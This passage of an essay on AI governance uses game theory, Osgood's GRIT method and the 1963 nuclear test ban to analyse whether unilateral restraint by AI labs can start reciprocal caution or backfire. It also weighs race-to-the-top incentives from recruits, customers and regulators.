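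In the pacing pattern, the leader may pause while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. A trailing lab that ignores the leader's restraint may therefore still be willing to hold back once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The hidden breach in the two-lab game has the same effect.

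Safety research may not advance at a steady rate in a real race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, which makes the next level more dangerous.

Both 2026 models assume that labs share the loss from a catastrophe, but some of the danger falls on the careless lab alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a company advances by 1 step in each round if it works safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Unsafe work always brings a larger gain within the round, but each unsafe choice makes the company more likely to lose all its earnings at the end. The company therefore has a reason to be careful even if its competitor isn't. That helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each halted training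 after accidents involving their own models, without either needing to follow the other.

### Osgood's method for starting cooperation

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way for rivals to begin cooperating without first reaching an agreement. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting at Harvard that every move in the Cold War produced a matching military reaction. He hoped that conciliatory moves could produce matching responses. In a 1962 book, he called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

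The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules. A country should announce each step before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and explicitly invite the other side to respond. It should take steps in several fields and continue for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond immediately, but take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small enough to reverse safely but large and indisputable enough to convince an adversary that something has changed.

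The standard example is President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, announcing that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline and, within about six weeks, on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Russia Matters adds that in the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and withdrew some troops from the front lines in Central Europe.

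Historians have several other explanations for the Soviet response. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the two sides had already arranged to negotiate. Goodby traces Kennedy's pursuit of a negotiated ban to April 1961, when he continued President Eisenhower's policy. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which may have made an understanding with Washington more attractive. Wang (2020) notes that the treaty made the quarrel worse. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, counted the treaty as a success for unilateral pressure but wrote that the Soviet Union had urged it first.

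It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center article, he knew the book. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said he had only recently heard of GRIT himself, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have read the book without telling Bundy, but Bundy's account makes it less likely that Kennedy used the method deliberately.

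The test-ban treaty is weak evidence for Osgood's theory because both sides had been working towards one for years. The bomber halt and the later cutbacks are better evidence because they were not part of the test-ban talks, although neither side gave up anything it couldn't get back. The reciprocal moves had also slowed by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that Washington began to fear losing control when the Soviet Union offered initiatives of its own, and that allies such as West Germany objected. Time's *Cold War* had reported West German fears that the talks would raise East Germany's diplomatic status.

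Both countries could continue testing underground, where it was harder to check what the other was doing. An essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and this treaty the outstanding example.

An earlier halt to nuclear testing shows that restraint can break down even when rivals match it. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, the halt took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

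Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators fits Osgood's rules fairly well. Amodei announced it publicly, asked other labs to do the same, and chose a step that required little sacrifice and that outsiders could partly check. Within hours, Altman promised to match it. The November delay was harder for a rival to answer, because outsiders could not see the original schedule and Amodei aimed his proposals mainly at Congress. Competition law also makes it awkward for a lab to invite a rival to slow down, as Osgood advises.

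Osgood's method works best when rivals want to cooperate but mistrust each other, as in the stag hunt. A conciliatory step shows what a lab intends, but it doesn't reduce what a competitor can gain by going alone. Horowitz made a similar objection in 1965, arguing that advocates of unilateral steps underestimated real conflicts of national interest. A lab also has more than one rival to persuade, and in Gan's main scenario small steps get no response.

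### How a race to the top would work

Osgood hoped restraint would change how a rival saw the side that held back. In a race to the top, recruits, customers and regulators reward the more careful lab, so its rivals have a selfish reason to copy it.

In the two-lab game, a lab that holds back alone gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Suppose engineers and customers who prefer careful companies move from the rival to the careful lab, and this transfers 1.5 points. The careful lab now gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by racing too, and the rival gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. Each lab now does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Any transfer of more than 1 point would have the same effect.

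The evidence for this comes mainly from Amodei's account of what recruits tell the companies they rejected. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. His account is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he names no company that changed a practice for this reason.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, points out that recruits' stated reasons for joining a company may be unreliable. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might praise a safety practice that had little to do with their decision to join, and other companies would then overestimate how much the practice helps recruiting. A better test would compare how many candidates accepted a company's offers before and after it adopted a practice, accounting for pay and other attractions.

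Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for better practices across the industry to make up for the extra speed. Whether someone can reasonably accept that speed depends on how close they think Anthropic's standards are to good enough. Mowshowitz also notes that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is stronger from the front.

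Companies are also rewarded more for practices that outsiders can see. An engineer comparing job offers can read a company's published safety policy, but can't tell whether the company would stop training when the policy requires it. Rivals can therefore get much of the reward by copying the document. Some customers also prefer fewer restrictions, and Amodei has complained that competitors use Anthropic's filters as a selling point against it.

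Regulators can be more demanding than recruits because they can inspect and punish companies. Askell and colleagues compare two voluntary schemes, one for American nuclear plants and one for chemical companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. If one lab shows that a practice is affordable, lawmakers may find it easier to require it of everyone.

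### How restraint can backfire

A lab that announces it is withholding a model also tells competitors that such a model is possible, and perhaps how far ahead it is. In the game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The best evidence of this effect would be dated records showing that a competitor started or expanded a similar project because of the announcement. Releasing the model would reveal even more, so the fair comparison is with withholding it secretly. Anthropic did roughly that with a chatbot in 2022, and rumours of it still seem to have reached OpenAI.

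Restraint can also let a less careful lab take the lead. Evidence for this would have to show that a rival overtook the restrained lab because of the delay, and that the rival's safeguards did worse on the same tests. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, but that alone does not show that the less careful company gained. Even if both labs are equally careful, a leader that gives up its lead may have less room for caution later. In the same model at full enmity, a leader 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

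Finally, a company may hold back mainly for publicity. If so, its gestures should tend to come just before product launches or share sales, require little sacrifice, and end once they start to hurt the business. Internal plans would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that the company never intended to release the model on the original date. A delay that the company kept secret, or continued after press interest had faded and customers had begun to leave, would count against this explanation. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a rival that sees a pause as advertising has no reason to make a sacrifice of its own.
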